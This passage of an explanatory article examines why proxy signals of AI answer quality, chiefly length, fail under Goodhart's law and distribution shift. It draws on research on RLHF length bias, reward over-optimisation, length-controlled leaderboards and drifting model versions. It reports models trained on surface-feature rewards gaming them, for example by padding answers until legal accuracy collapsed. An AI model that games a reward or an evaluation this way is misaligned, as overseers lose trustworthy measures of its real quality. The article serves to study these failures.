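# Why surface signals of AI output quality fail when models change

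## Proxy signals, Goodhart's law and distribution shift

Surface signals of AI output quality are features of a text that a person or program can detect without judging its content, such as length, word choice or polish. People rely on them because judging the output of a language model (a program that learns from a large body of writing to produce text) often takes a lot of time or effort. A pharmacist may need ten minutes to decide whether a 600-word answer about drug interactions is right, whereas a program can count its words almost instantly.

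A proxy signal is an easily measured feature that people use in place of a property that is hard to measure. That property, called the target property, may be correctness, care, honesty, or whether a human wrote the text. The connection between the two is only statistical. For example, short answers from one model may have been wrong more often than long ones over some period, even though shortness does not make an answer wrong. Developers replace their models every few months, and sometimes change a model without changing its name. Any such update can weaken, remove or reverse the connection. Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, and distribution shift, from statistics, explain most of how this happens.

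### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a model answers customers' questions, and of every 1,000 answers, 200 are bad and 800 are good. A reviewer who doesn't have time to read them all flags every answer under 100 words. The developer then releases a new version that still gives 200 bad answers per 1,000, but the lengths of its answers are distributed differently.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before the update | After the update |
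|---|---|---|
| Short and bad | 160 | 40 |
| Short and good | 80 | 200 |
| Long and bad | 40 | 160 |
| Long and good | 720 | 600 |
| Flags | 240 | 240 |
| Precision | 67% | 17% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 25% |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, 160 out of 240 before the update. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad answers that the reviewer flags, 160 out of 200. The false positive rate is the share of good answers that the reviewer flags, 80 out of 800.

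After the update, an answer's length barely predicts its quality. Of the answers the rule flags, 17% are bad, slightly less than the 20% a reviewer would find by picking answers at random. Flagging long answers instead would hardly help, because only 21% of them (160 out of 760) are bad, and the reviewer would have to read three quarters of all the answers.

The reviewer flags 240 answers both times, so a dashboard that tracked flags per thousand answers would show no change. The new model writes longer bad answers and shorter good ones, and the effects on the count cancel out. If only the bad answers had grown longer, the count would have halved to 120, and if only the good answers had shrunk, it would have risen to 360. Somebody would probably have looked into either change. A cancellation this exact is contrived, but a count of flags never shows how many of the flags are right. To find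 that out, someone has to read a sample of the flagged answers, and to estimate recall, a sample of the unflagged ones too. A small sample gives only a rough figure.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that any regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as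 a throwaway line and says it rested on limited observation, with no deeper analysis.

The wording most people know came more than twenty years later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less and less between students as everyone comes to expect it. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had put it almost the same way in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996).

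Under either wording, the original correlation can have been real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, more loosely, with births a year or so later. If a government that wanted fewer births restricted ring sales, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would collapse. It was real, but it depended on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Steele quotes Goodhart to the same effect: past relationships depended on the authorities' policy aims at the time, so nobody could guarantee that they would continue under a different policy. Similarly, in the reviewer example, short answers really were worse for as long as the developer kept training the model in the same way.

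### Four variants, applied to answer length

Goodhart's remark describes an outcome but not its mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) explain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Optimisation here means any effort to increase a number by selecting or changing things. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. Below, the goal G is the quality of an answer and the proxy M is its length, on a scale that makes the two comparable.

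**Regressional.** This variant needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as

M = G + noise

where the noise is all the length that has nothing to do with quality, such as a chatty style or a question that happens to need a long list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If the two are independent and both follow a bell curve, the quality to expect at a given length score m is

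E(G given M = m) = 50 + k × (m − 50), with k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)) = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5

An answer with a length score of 70 then has an expected quality of 60, and one with a score of 90 has an expected quality of 70. Whoever picks the longest answers gets good ones on average, but their quality is lower on average than their length scores. This gap grows as length becomes noisier. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, k drops to 0.2, and the answer that scores 70 has an expected quality of only 54. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because it occurs with every inexact measure.

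The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the regressional variant should count as Goodhart's law. It argues that if tall basketball players are on average better than short ones, choosing by height is a decent if imperfect method, and it gets no worse at the upper end. This objection seems right for a reviewer's signal. In the formula, k is 0.5 at a score of 70 and still 0.5 at a score of 90, so selection has not damaged the relationship. The regressional variant explains the errors the reviewer was making all along, but not why a signal would get worse overnight. An update that doubled the standard deviation of the noise would make the signal worse, but because the model had changed, not because of selection.

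The argument depends more on the bell curves than it seems to. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports what happens when the gap between proxy and goal has a heavier tail than the goal, which means roughly that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. As that imbalance grows, selecting hard on the proxy first becomes useless and then harmful, because the top items rank high because of their error. Answer length could have this problem in a model that occasionally gets stuck in a loop and repeats a paragraph forty times, since nearly all of its very longest answers would be loops.

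In the **extremal** form, selection pushes the proxy into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the reviewer worked out the link between length and quality on answers of 50 to 400 words. Within that range, longer answers were better because they included the exceptions and intermediate steps. The reviewer has no data on 3,000-word answers, where the extra text may be repetition that buries the one sentence the customer needed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The rule may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line drawn through a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may differ beyond some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design speed. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives a modest remedy, which is to choose a proxy value that is high but still within the region where the relationship was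 learned.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They built small artificial worlds (grids, trees, random networks of states) in which they knew the true reward, trained simulated agents on proxy rewards at varying distances from it, and increased the optimization pressure step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. Their explanation is geometric. While an agent has room to move freely, a step that gains proxy reward also gains true reward, provided that the two point in broadly the same direction. Once the agent reaches the edge of what is possible, it can only move along the edge, and a move that still gains proxy reward may lose true reward. Something similar could happen with answer length. A model might improve its answers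 by lengthening them while there are missing steps to add, but after that it can only lengthen them with padding.

The 19.3% figure comes from toy worlds with randomly drawn rewards and is not an estimate for language models. It does show that the collapse is common but not inevitable. Researchers working on language models call the harmful stretch over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

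The causal form of Goodhart's law applies when a developer notices that longer answers tend to be better and orders the model to write at least 300 words every time. Length and quality used to rise together because both depended on how much of the problem the model had worked out. The order makes answers longer without making the model work out more of the problem, so bad answers now run to 300 words as well. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an intervention on the shared cause itself. If the developer gives the model the maximum time for every question, both length and quality may go up, but the remaining differences in length come from other sources and no longer help a reviewer sort the answers.

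*Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a useful test for this variant, which disappears when one selects outputs by the proxy instead of changing the proxy directly. If longer drafts have tended to be better, a person who asks for five drafts and keeps the longest can still benefit from that correlation, but a person who asks for longer drafts cannot.

The last variant, **adversarial** Goodhart, requires a second party with its own aims. Suppose a firm pays contractors for every answer that passes review, and the contractors use the model to write the answers. Once they learn that short answers get flagged, they pad the short ones, good and bad alike. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, the older observation that a social indicator becomes more prone to corruption the more people use it to make decisions. They also connect it with a story, which they call supposed, that British officials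 in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, adversarial behaviour is the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticises the adversarial category as very broad compared with the others, and notes that it is defined in terms of agents while the others are largely statistical. This criticism has some merit, because an adversary works through the other three mechanisms. The contractors who pad their answers, for example, are manipulating the measure directly, as the developer did with the order for 300 words. But an adversary also responds to changes. If the reviewer adds a rule, the contractors will change their behaviour, and this affects the choice of remedy.

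### Distribution shift

In every variant so far, someone is optimizing the proxy. A signal can also fail when nobody is optimizing it, if people use it on data that differ from the data they calibrated it on. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift.

Write x for the feature (short or long) and y for the target property (good or bad). The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination, and it splits into two factors:

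p(x, y) = p(x) p(y given x)

Before the update, 24% of answers were short and 67% of short answers were bad, so 16% of all answers (0.24 × 0.67) were both short and bad. The same 16% can be calculated as p(y) p(x given y), since 20% of answers were bad and 80% of the bad ones were short. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) classifies shifts by the factor that changes. The right-hand column applies each kind of shift to the reviewer's rule, starting from the state before the update.

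| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Invented case, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | 120 short answers instead of 240: precision 67%, recall 63% |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | 50 bad answers instead of 200: precision 30%, recall 80% |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | p(x) | 240 short answers, 40 of them bad: precision 17%, recall 20% |

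In the covariate case, the new model writes short answers half as often, but a short answer is just as likely to be bad as before. The flags are therefore still reliable, though they miss more bad answers because a larger share of them are now long.

Under label shift, a reviewer who watches only precision can mistake an improvement in the model for a failure of the signal. Here the model has improved and gives only 50 bad answers in 1,000. The rule still catches four fifths of the bad answers and wrongly flags one good answer in ten, which comes to 40 correct flags and 95 mistaken ones. Precision drops from 67% to 30% because there are fewer bad answers to find, even though the distribution of lengths within good answers and within bad answers has not changed.

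In concept shift, the same feature value comes to mean something different about the target property. The original example shows this kind of shift. Short answers make up 24% of the total both before and after, and bad answers make up 20%, but the chance that a short answer is bad fell from 67% to 17%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) characterises concept shift by a change in both conditional distributions. Both change in the example, since the share of bad answers that are short also fell, from 80% to 20%, while the share of good answers that are short rose from 10% to 25%. In real updates, a new model will usually change both how often a feature occurs and what it indicates.

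A reviewer who has only the lengths of the new answers, and no verdicts on them, cannot tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Suppose the number of short answers drops from 240 to 135. Under label shift, this means that the model has improved to 50 bad answers in 1,000 and that 30% of the flags are correct. Under covariate shift, the same drop means about 136 bad answers in 1,000, with 67% of the flags correct. Under concept shift, the lengths may not change at all, so the reviewer would see no sign of a shift.

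*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from past data, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship it has learned. The paper reports no known method for countering concept shift in quantification, the task of estimating how many items in a batch belong to each class. Handling concept shift requires either an assumption from outside the data about what stayed the same or someone to judge a batch of new answers.

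### Four routes to failure

The column of figures after the update could be the end point of quite different histories, and they call for different responses.

*Training rewards the feature.* Developers commonly train models on human ratings. If raters favour long answers, training will reward length, and the model will learn to make its bad answers as long as its good ones. This is Goodhart's law proper, because training has optimised for length in place of quality, perhaps without anyone noticing. Karwowski and colleagues point out that optimising against a learned reward is also a distribution shift, since a reward that was accurate on the training data may fail on the optimised system's behaviour. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the same overlap for benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. A benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed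 distribution, so a high score does not prove that a model will perform well elsewhere. Once developers tune their models towards the benchmark, the score increasingly measures the tuning.

*Developers remove the feature because users dislike it.* Customers complain that the model rambles, the developer trains it to be brief, and many good answers drop below 100 words. Here too somebody changes length deliberately. But the developer wants brevity for its own sake, not as a stand-in for correctness, so the developer is not optimising a proxy as Manheim and Garrabrant define it. The reviewer faces only distribution shift, though the mechanics resemble the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The classification depends on the motive, however. If users dislike a feature because it gives away careless or machine-written text, the developer removes it because it is a signal, which is much closer to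 what Goodhart had in mind. In that case, we can also expect the developer to remove the next telltale feature.

*An unrelated update changes the feature.* For example, the developer adds more computer code to the training data or switches the house style from paragraphs to lists, and output lengths change. This is purely distribution shift, because nobody was considering length or the reviewer.

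*People who know the test adapt to it.* This is Goodhart's law proper, in its adversarial form, and the contractors who pad their answers are an example. It can happen without any change to the model, although an update that makes the model better at writing to a requested length will make padding easier.

If distribution shift is the only cause, the reviewer can respond by measuring again. This means having a new sample of answers judged, then setting a new threshold if one works and dropping the feature if none does. In the example, there may be no threshold that works, because short and long answers now differ so little. The new result will hold until the next update, because nothing is optimizing for the feature in the meantime.

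When a signal fails because of Goodhart's law, recalibrating it helps only until the contractors or the model adapt again. If the reviewer raises the threshold to 150 words, the contractors will pad to 160, and if the developer adjusts the length reward after each release, the model will learn the adjusted reward. It makes more sense to stop rewarding the signal, which for a developer means keeping length out of the reward. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret from the people it is used on, though it describes secrecy as unlikely to hold against a much more intelligent adversary. It also suggests using two proxies with independent errors, one to select items and the other to estimate how good the selected items really are.

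That independence is hard to get. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal reasoning with a reward based only on surface features. The reward rose, but accuracy fell on all 16 tasks of a legal benchmark and reached zero on nine. The researchers had designed a separate diagnostic score to catch this kind of failure, but it shared features with the reward. Before training, the score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, with right and wrong answers spread across that range. After training, nearly every answer scored about 0.99, and almost all of them were wrong. A second diagnostic, based on the structure of citations instead of their number, was more independent but too weak to be useful on its own. The reviewer in the example would likewise gain nothing by counting sentences instead of words, since the same padding would inflate both counts.

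## Answer length as a sign of a good answer

People who compare two answers tend to pick the longer one, often with good reason. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that raters typically score thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and that some users ask for more detail. Length was therefore some evidence of quality, or at least of rated quality, before developers began to train models on the ratings.

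### From raters' choices to a training target

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two stages. In the first, developers collect pairs of answers, record which one a rater preferred, and train a reward model on these choices. The reward model assigns each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices by the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

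If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Raters see few of the answers written in this stage, so if the reward model has learned to overvalue some feature, they have little chance to correct it.

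*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from this training was due to answer length. The study used a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack's preferences come from upvotes on a technical question site, and RLCD's come from a program that prompted a model to write one helpful and one unhelpful reply. Lengths are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

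| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
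| Win rate, training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The first two rows show a weak preference becoming a strong one. In the WebGPT data, always guessing that the rater chose the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet when the reward model trained on those data scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced the amplification to the training pairs. For most pairs, the reward models predicted almost no difference in score between the two answers throughout training. Their confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, and so did most of their confident mistakes. Length is much easier for a reward model to learn than the quality of an argument, so it influenced the scores far more than it had influenced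 the raters.

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came from writing longer answers. At any given length, the trained model's answers scored about the same as before. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, partly because the untrained model's answers were already close to the maximum length. On both datasets, the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so a reviewer who had set a threshold for suspiciously short answers on the old model would almost never have flagged one from the new model.

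The experiment with a reward based purely on length is harder to interpret. Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and used

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, whatever it says. Training on this formula gave about the same win rates as training on learned preferences. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and such judges may themselves favour long answers. But a bias in the judges can't be the whole explanation, because the last row of the table comes from answers that were longer still on WebGPT and RLCD, and those won only about half the time.

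That result also runs against the rule of thumb in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that picking the longest of several drafts can work where demanding longer drafts cannot, because here demanding longer drafts worked better. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour ruled out repetition and other padding, so the model could only reach the target length by writing more descriptively. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD and from 56% to 53% on WebGPT. Some of the extra length may therefore have improved the answers. But the standard comparison of win rates could not distinguish a model trained on preferences from one trained on a token count.

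Balancing the preference data by length helped on one of three datasets. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the untrained model's, and simulated raters preferred them to the standard model's answers in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model then predicted preferences correctly only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. These are small models from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

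### When more reward means worse answers

In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, training on a flawed reward still produced answers that the judges liked better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when the optimisation continues. Collecting human judgements at every step would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

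The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from its starting point, follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which for this method is at most about ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 6 answers gives a gold score of about 0.74. The best of 150 gives 1.00, the highest possible, and the best of 22,000 gives 0.75. Almost all the extra selection beyond 150 goes into finding answers that exploit the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models and more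 training data reduced the damage. Their gold standard was itself a model, so the curves show a proxy parting from its source, and the peak for human judges could lie elsewhere.

The decline came very early in the legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward*, where the surface-feature reward was

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

The researchers measured each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions and told it to end each response with the line "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". A correct answer with no other text received a reward of about −1.1. In the second half of training, responses averaged about 1.0, whether or not they contained an answer.

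After training, the model's accuracy on 320 new questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%, and the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%. The average response grew from 107 to 193 words, although length had the smallest weight in the reward. The researchers limited responses to 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept increasing up to about 308 words, which was more than would fit. By the end of training, responses were reaching the limit, which could cut off the answer because it was supposed to come last.

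The model may therefore have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have reached the length limit before it got to one. The researchers say they can't yet tell which, but that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it. On the few questions it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, against 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% is based on about 35 answers. A smaller test gave the opposite result, with one right out of five. The experiment was also a single training run with one choice of weights. It is good evidence that rewarding surface features can ruin a model's usefulness, but weak evidence about what happened to the model's legal reasoning.

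The collapse was barely visible in one of the researchers' own measures. They scored each response +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and recorded the average throughout training. On the 320 questions, the reported rates imply an average of about 0.10 before training and 0.04 after. The average changed little because the model had stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Longer bad answers and shorter good ones offset each other in a similar way in the reviewer's count of flags.

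The failed diagnostic, which the researchers called the Confidence Theater Score, was meant to measure how lawyerly a response looked. It combined citations, legal terms and length, with weights of 0.40 per citation, 0.35 per legal term and 0.25 per word. One citation therefore raised the score only as much as 1.6 words. A response has a hundred or more words and usually no citations, so in practice the score measured length, the feature that training was pushing hardest.

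The score also had little room to rise. Under the researchers' formula, a two-word response scores about 0.44, a 107-word response about 0.90 and a 193-word response about 0.99. The untrained model's average response was already near the top of the scale, so nobody could have relied on a large increase as a warning. Even before training, higher-scoring responses were slightly less likely to be correct. If the researchers had plotted the score against word count before using it, they would have seen both problems.

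### Comparing models at equal length

Public rankings of language models also depend on choices between pairs of answers, so a model can climb them by writing more. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, visitors enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. AlpacaEval does something similar automatically, with a language model as the judge and a fixed baseline model as the opponent. Both now offer a correction for length. They fit a regression that predicts each result from the strength of the two models and the difference in length, and then calculate the result for a difference of zero. In its simplest form the regression is

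ln(p / (1 − p)) = s + c × d

where p is the chance that model A beats model B, s is A's advantage in strength, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and c is the effect of that difference.

In an invented example, A and B are compared 1,000 times. A's answer is one unit longer (d = 1) in 800 comparisons, and A wins 584 of those (73%). A's answer is one unit shorter (d = −1) in the other 200, and A wins 70 of those (35%). A's overall win rate is 65%. The left-hand side of the formula is 0.99 for a win rate of 73% and −0.62 for 35%. The midpoint of these two values is s = 0.19, and half the distance between them is c = 0.81. When the answers are equally long (d = 0), p is about 55%, so most of A's apparent lead came from writing the longer answer in four comparisons out of five.

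Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use a fuller version:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (θ_A − θ_B) + φ × tanh(d / σ) + (ψ_A − ψ_B) × γ

The θ terms are the strengths of the two models, and σ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so an answer 2,000 words longer is adjusted hardly more than one 1,000 words longer. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ of each instruction, which may affect one model more than the other. The corrected win rate is the average of the probabilities over all the instructions, calculated without the middle term.

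"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its correction for answer length by asking a single model, GPT-4 Turbo, to be either concise or verbose. The model's win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But the Arena ranking came from voters who could also have favoured longer answers, so it was not an independent measure of quality.

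*Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced Chatbot Arena's version, which corrects for length, headings, lists and bold text. For each feature, the difference between two answers is divided by their combined total, so a 400-word answer compared with a 200-word one gives 200/600, or about 0.33, before standardisation. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031.

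Such a correction also takes credit from a model that writes more because it has worked out more of the problem. The regression treats useful extra sentences and padding alike, because it accounts only for their length. It also needs some comparisons in which the model that usually writes more gives the shorter answer. If A had written the longer answer all 1,000 times, the data could not have separated A's strength from the effect of length, and c would have had to be estimated from other pairs of models. A corrected ranking is best read as an estimate of which answers people would prefer at the same length. Someone who wants to know which model gives more useful answers, at whatever length it normally writes, may reasonably look at the uncorrected ranking too.

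A correction also covers only the features included in it. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. The score came from an experimental version, which Meta described in a note as "optimized for conversationality", and people could download only a different version. Readers of the experimental model's published answers found them long, chatty and full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd.

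With style control switched on, the experimental version had ranked fifth, a mild warning compared with the gap between second and 32nd. Style control adjusts for headings, lists, bold type and length, but not for a friendly tone. The two versions may also have differed in ways unrelated to style, so the gap doesn't measure how much chattiness raises a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. Picking the best of 27 scores would have inflated the published one somewhat even if all the variants had been equally good, because each score contains some luck.

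Anyone who used the ranking to choose a model was relying on a proxy measured on a different model with nearly the same name. Checking the version would have helped them more than any adjustment for answer length.

### Reward models trained against length

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now select their preference data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether this works. They prepared three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171 words, and a longer rewrite of the correct one averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column gives the result after Fein and colleagues' correction.

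| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, from 2023, shows an extreme form of the familiar bias toward long answers. It did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% on the long solutions came from length rather than mathematical ability. The four newer reward models have the opposite bias. They are much better at recognising a correct solution, but their scores fall by 7 to 25 percentage points when it is long, which leaves AllenAI-Llama-8B only slightly above chance.

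A reward model may reasonably mark down a 477-word solution to a school arithmetic problem, but it should still score that solution above a wrong one. The model that produced the rewrites could also have introduced mistakes into some of them, which would explain part of the drop. The last column suggests that these mistakes weren't the main cause, because for three of the four newer models most of the drop disappeared once Fein and colleagues removed the influence of length. They averaged each reward model's internal activity on long solutions and on short ones, took the difference between the averages as a length direction, and subtracted the activity's component along that direction before computing the score. This changed the newer models' accuracy on the short solutions by less than one percentage point.

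The direction of the bias also depends on the material. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised long solutions on the mathematics problems, but on a broad benchmark of conversation, safety and reasoning, its scores had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 with length. Fein and colleagues did not train language models on these scores, so how far such models would pick up the bias is unknown. But a developer who replaced an older reward model with a newer one between releases could reverse the pressure on length, and the new language model might write shorter answers for reasons unrelated to their correctness.

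Zhao and colleagues tried a more flexible correction because the bias does not follow a straight line. In the reward model they examined, the score rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. Subtracting a fixed amount per word would therefore subtract too little from short answers or too much from long ones. They trained a small second model to predict the reward from length alone, then retrained the reward model to match human preferences while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with that prediction.

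The researchers split their test pairs by whether raters had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. The original reward model, built on Google's open model Gemma2-9B, agreed with raters on 80.9% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer but only 47.6% of those where they chose the shorter one. After the correction, the figures were 69.1% and 66.4%. Overall agreement hardly moved, from 66.4% to 67.3%, so the overall figure alone would not have revealed the change. With a Qwen model, overall agreement fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Language models trained on the corrected scores wrote shorter answers and did better on length-controlled AlpacaEval. That benchmark removes the influence of length by design, so an improvement on it can't show that removing length was right.

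Zhao and colleagues' method pushes the correlation between reward and length towards zero, but in discussing its limits they question whether zero is the correct value. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. Zero is the right target if the excess over 50% comes entirely from a careless preference for length. But if some of it reflects explanations that really were more complete, a reward model with zero correlation has discarded part of what the raters correctly noticed. The preference data can't show which is true, so people would need to judge correctness and completeness separately. The right value probably also differs between tasks, such as an arithmetic problem and a request for a detailed report.

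### Drift under an unchanged name

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that answer lengths drift even in models whose version is supposed to be fixed. They used 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes comparing pairs of such models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Some of the models were dated versions that a company promises not to alter, and others had open weights, meaning that the developer had published the parameters as a fixed file. For 40 models with enough data, they estimated the monthly trend in answer length, controlling for the opposing model, the question's length and whether it was in English. Only 8 of the 40 passed their test for stability.

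The test was strict, since even a trend of 1.2% a month failed it. For about a quarter of the 32 models that failed, the estimated trend is within two standard errors of zero and could be chance. But answers from gpt-4-0125-preview, a dated OpenAI version, became 4.0% shorter each month, which adds up to nearly a quarter over the six and a half months of data if the trend was steady. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, grew by 5.9% a month, or about a quarter in four months. Answers from two older OpenAI versions, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, hardly changed in length in more than a year.

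The parameters of an open-weight model can't drift, but whoever runs the model can change the standing instructions that precede each question, the settings for choosing words or the maximum answer length. The questions may also have changed in ways the controls missed, such as shifting towards topics that need longer explanations. It is unclear from the data which of these happened. The distribution shift changed how often short answers appear, and may or may not have changed what a short answer indicates about quality. A reviewer who flags everything under 100 words would face the same uncertainty even if no one had announced a model update.

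Chen and colleagues mainly studied the voters on Chatbot Arena, who could pick a winner, call a tie or declare both answers bad. For the same pair of fixed models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so voters still agreed about which answer was better.

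Changes in who voted cannot fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared the same voters with themselves over time. However, they could identify voters only by a scrambled network address, which several people may share. New voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The share also rose by 1.16 points a month among pairs of models that passed the stability test, so the drift in answer lengths does not seem to explain the whole rise either. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as they became familiar with better models. They cannot tell whether voters demanded more or noticed more mistakes, because the log does not include the answers.

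Rising standards make it harder to test a length rule against ratings. If raters rate more answers of every length as bad, a larger share of the short ones will be bad by their standards. The reviewer's precision would then rise from one year to the next, even though the rule had become no better at telling bad answers from good ones.

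## Reasoning length as a sign of difficulty or error

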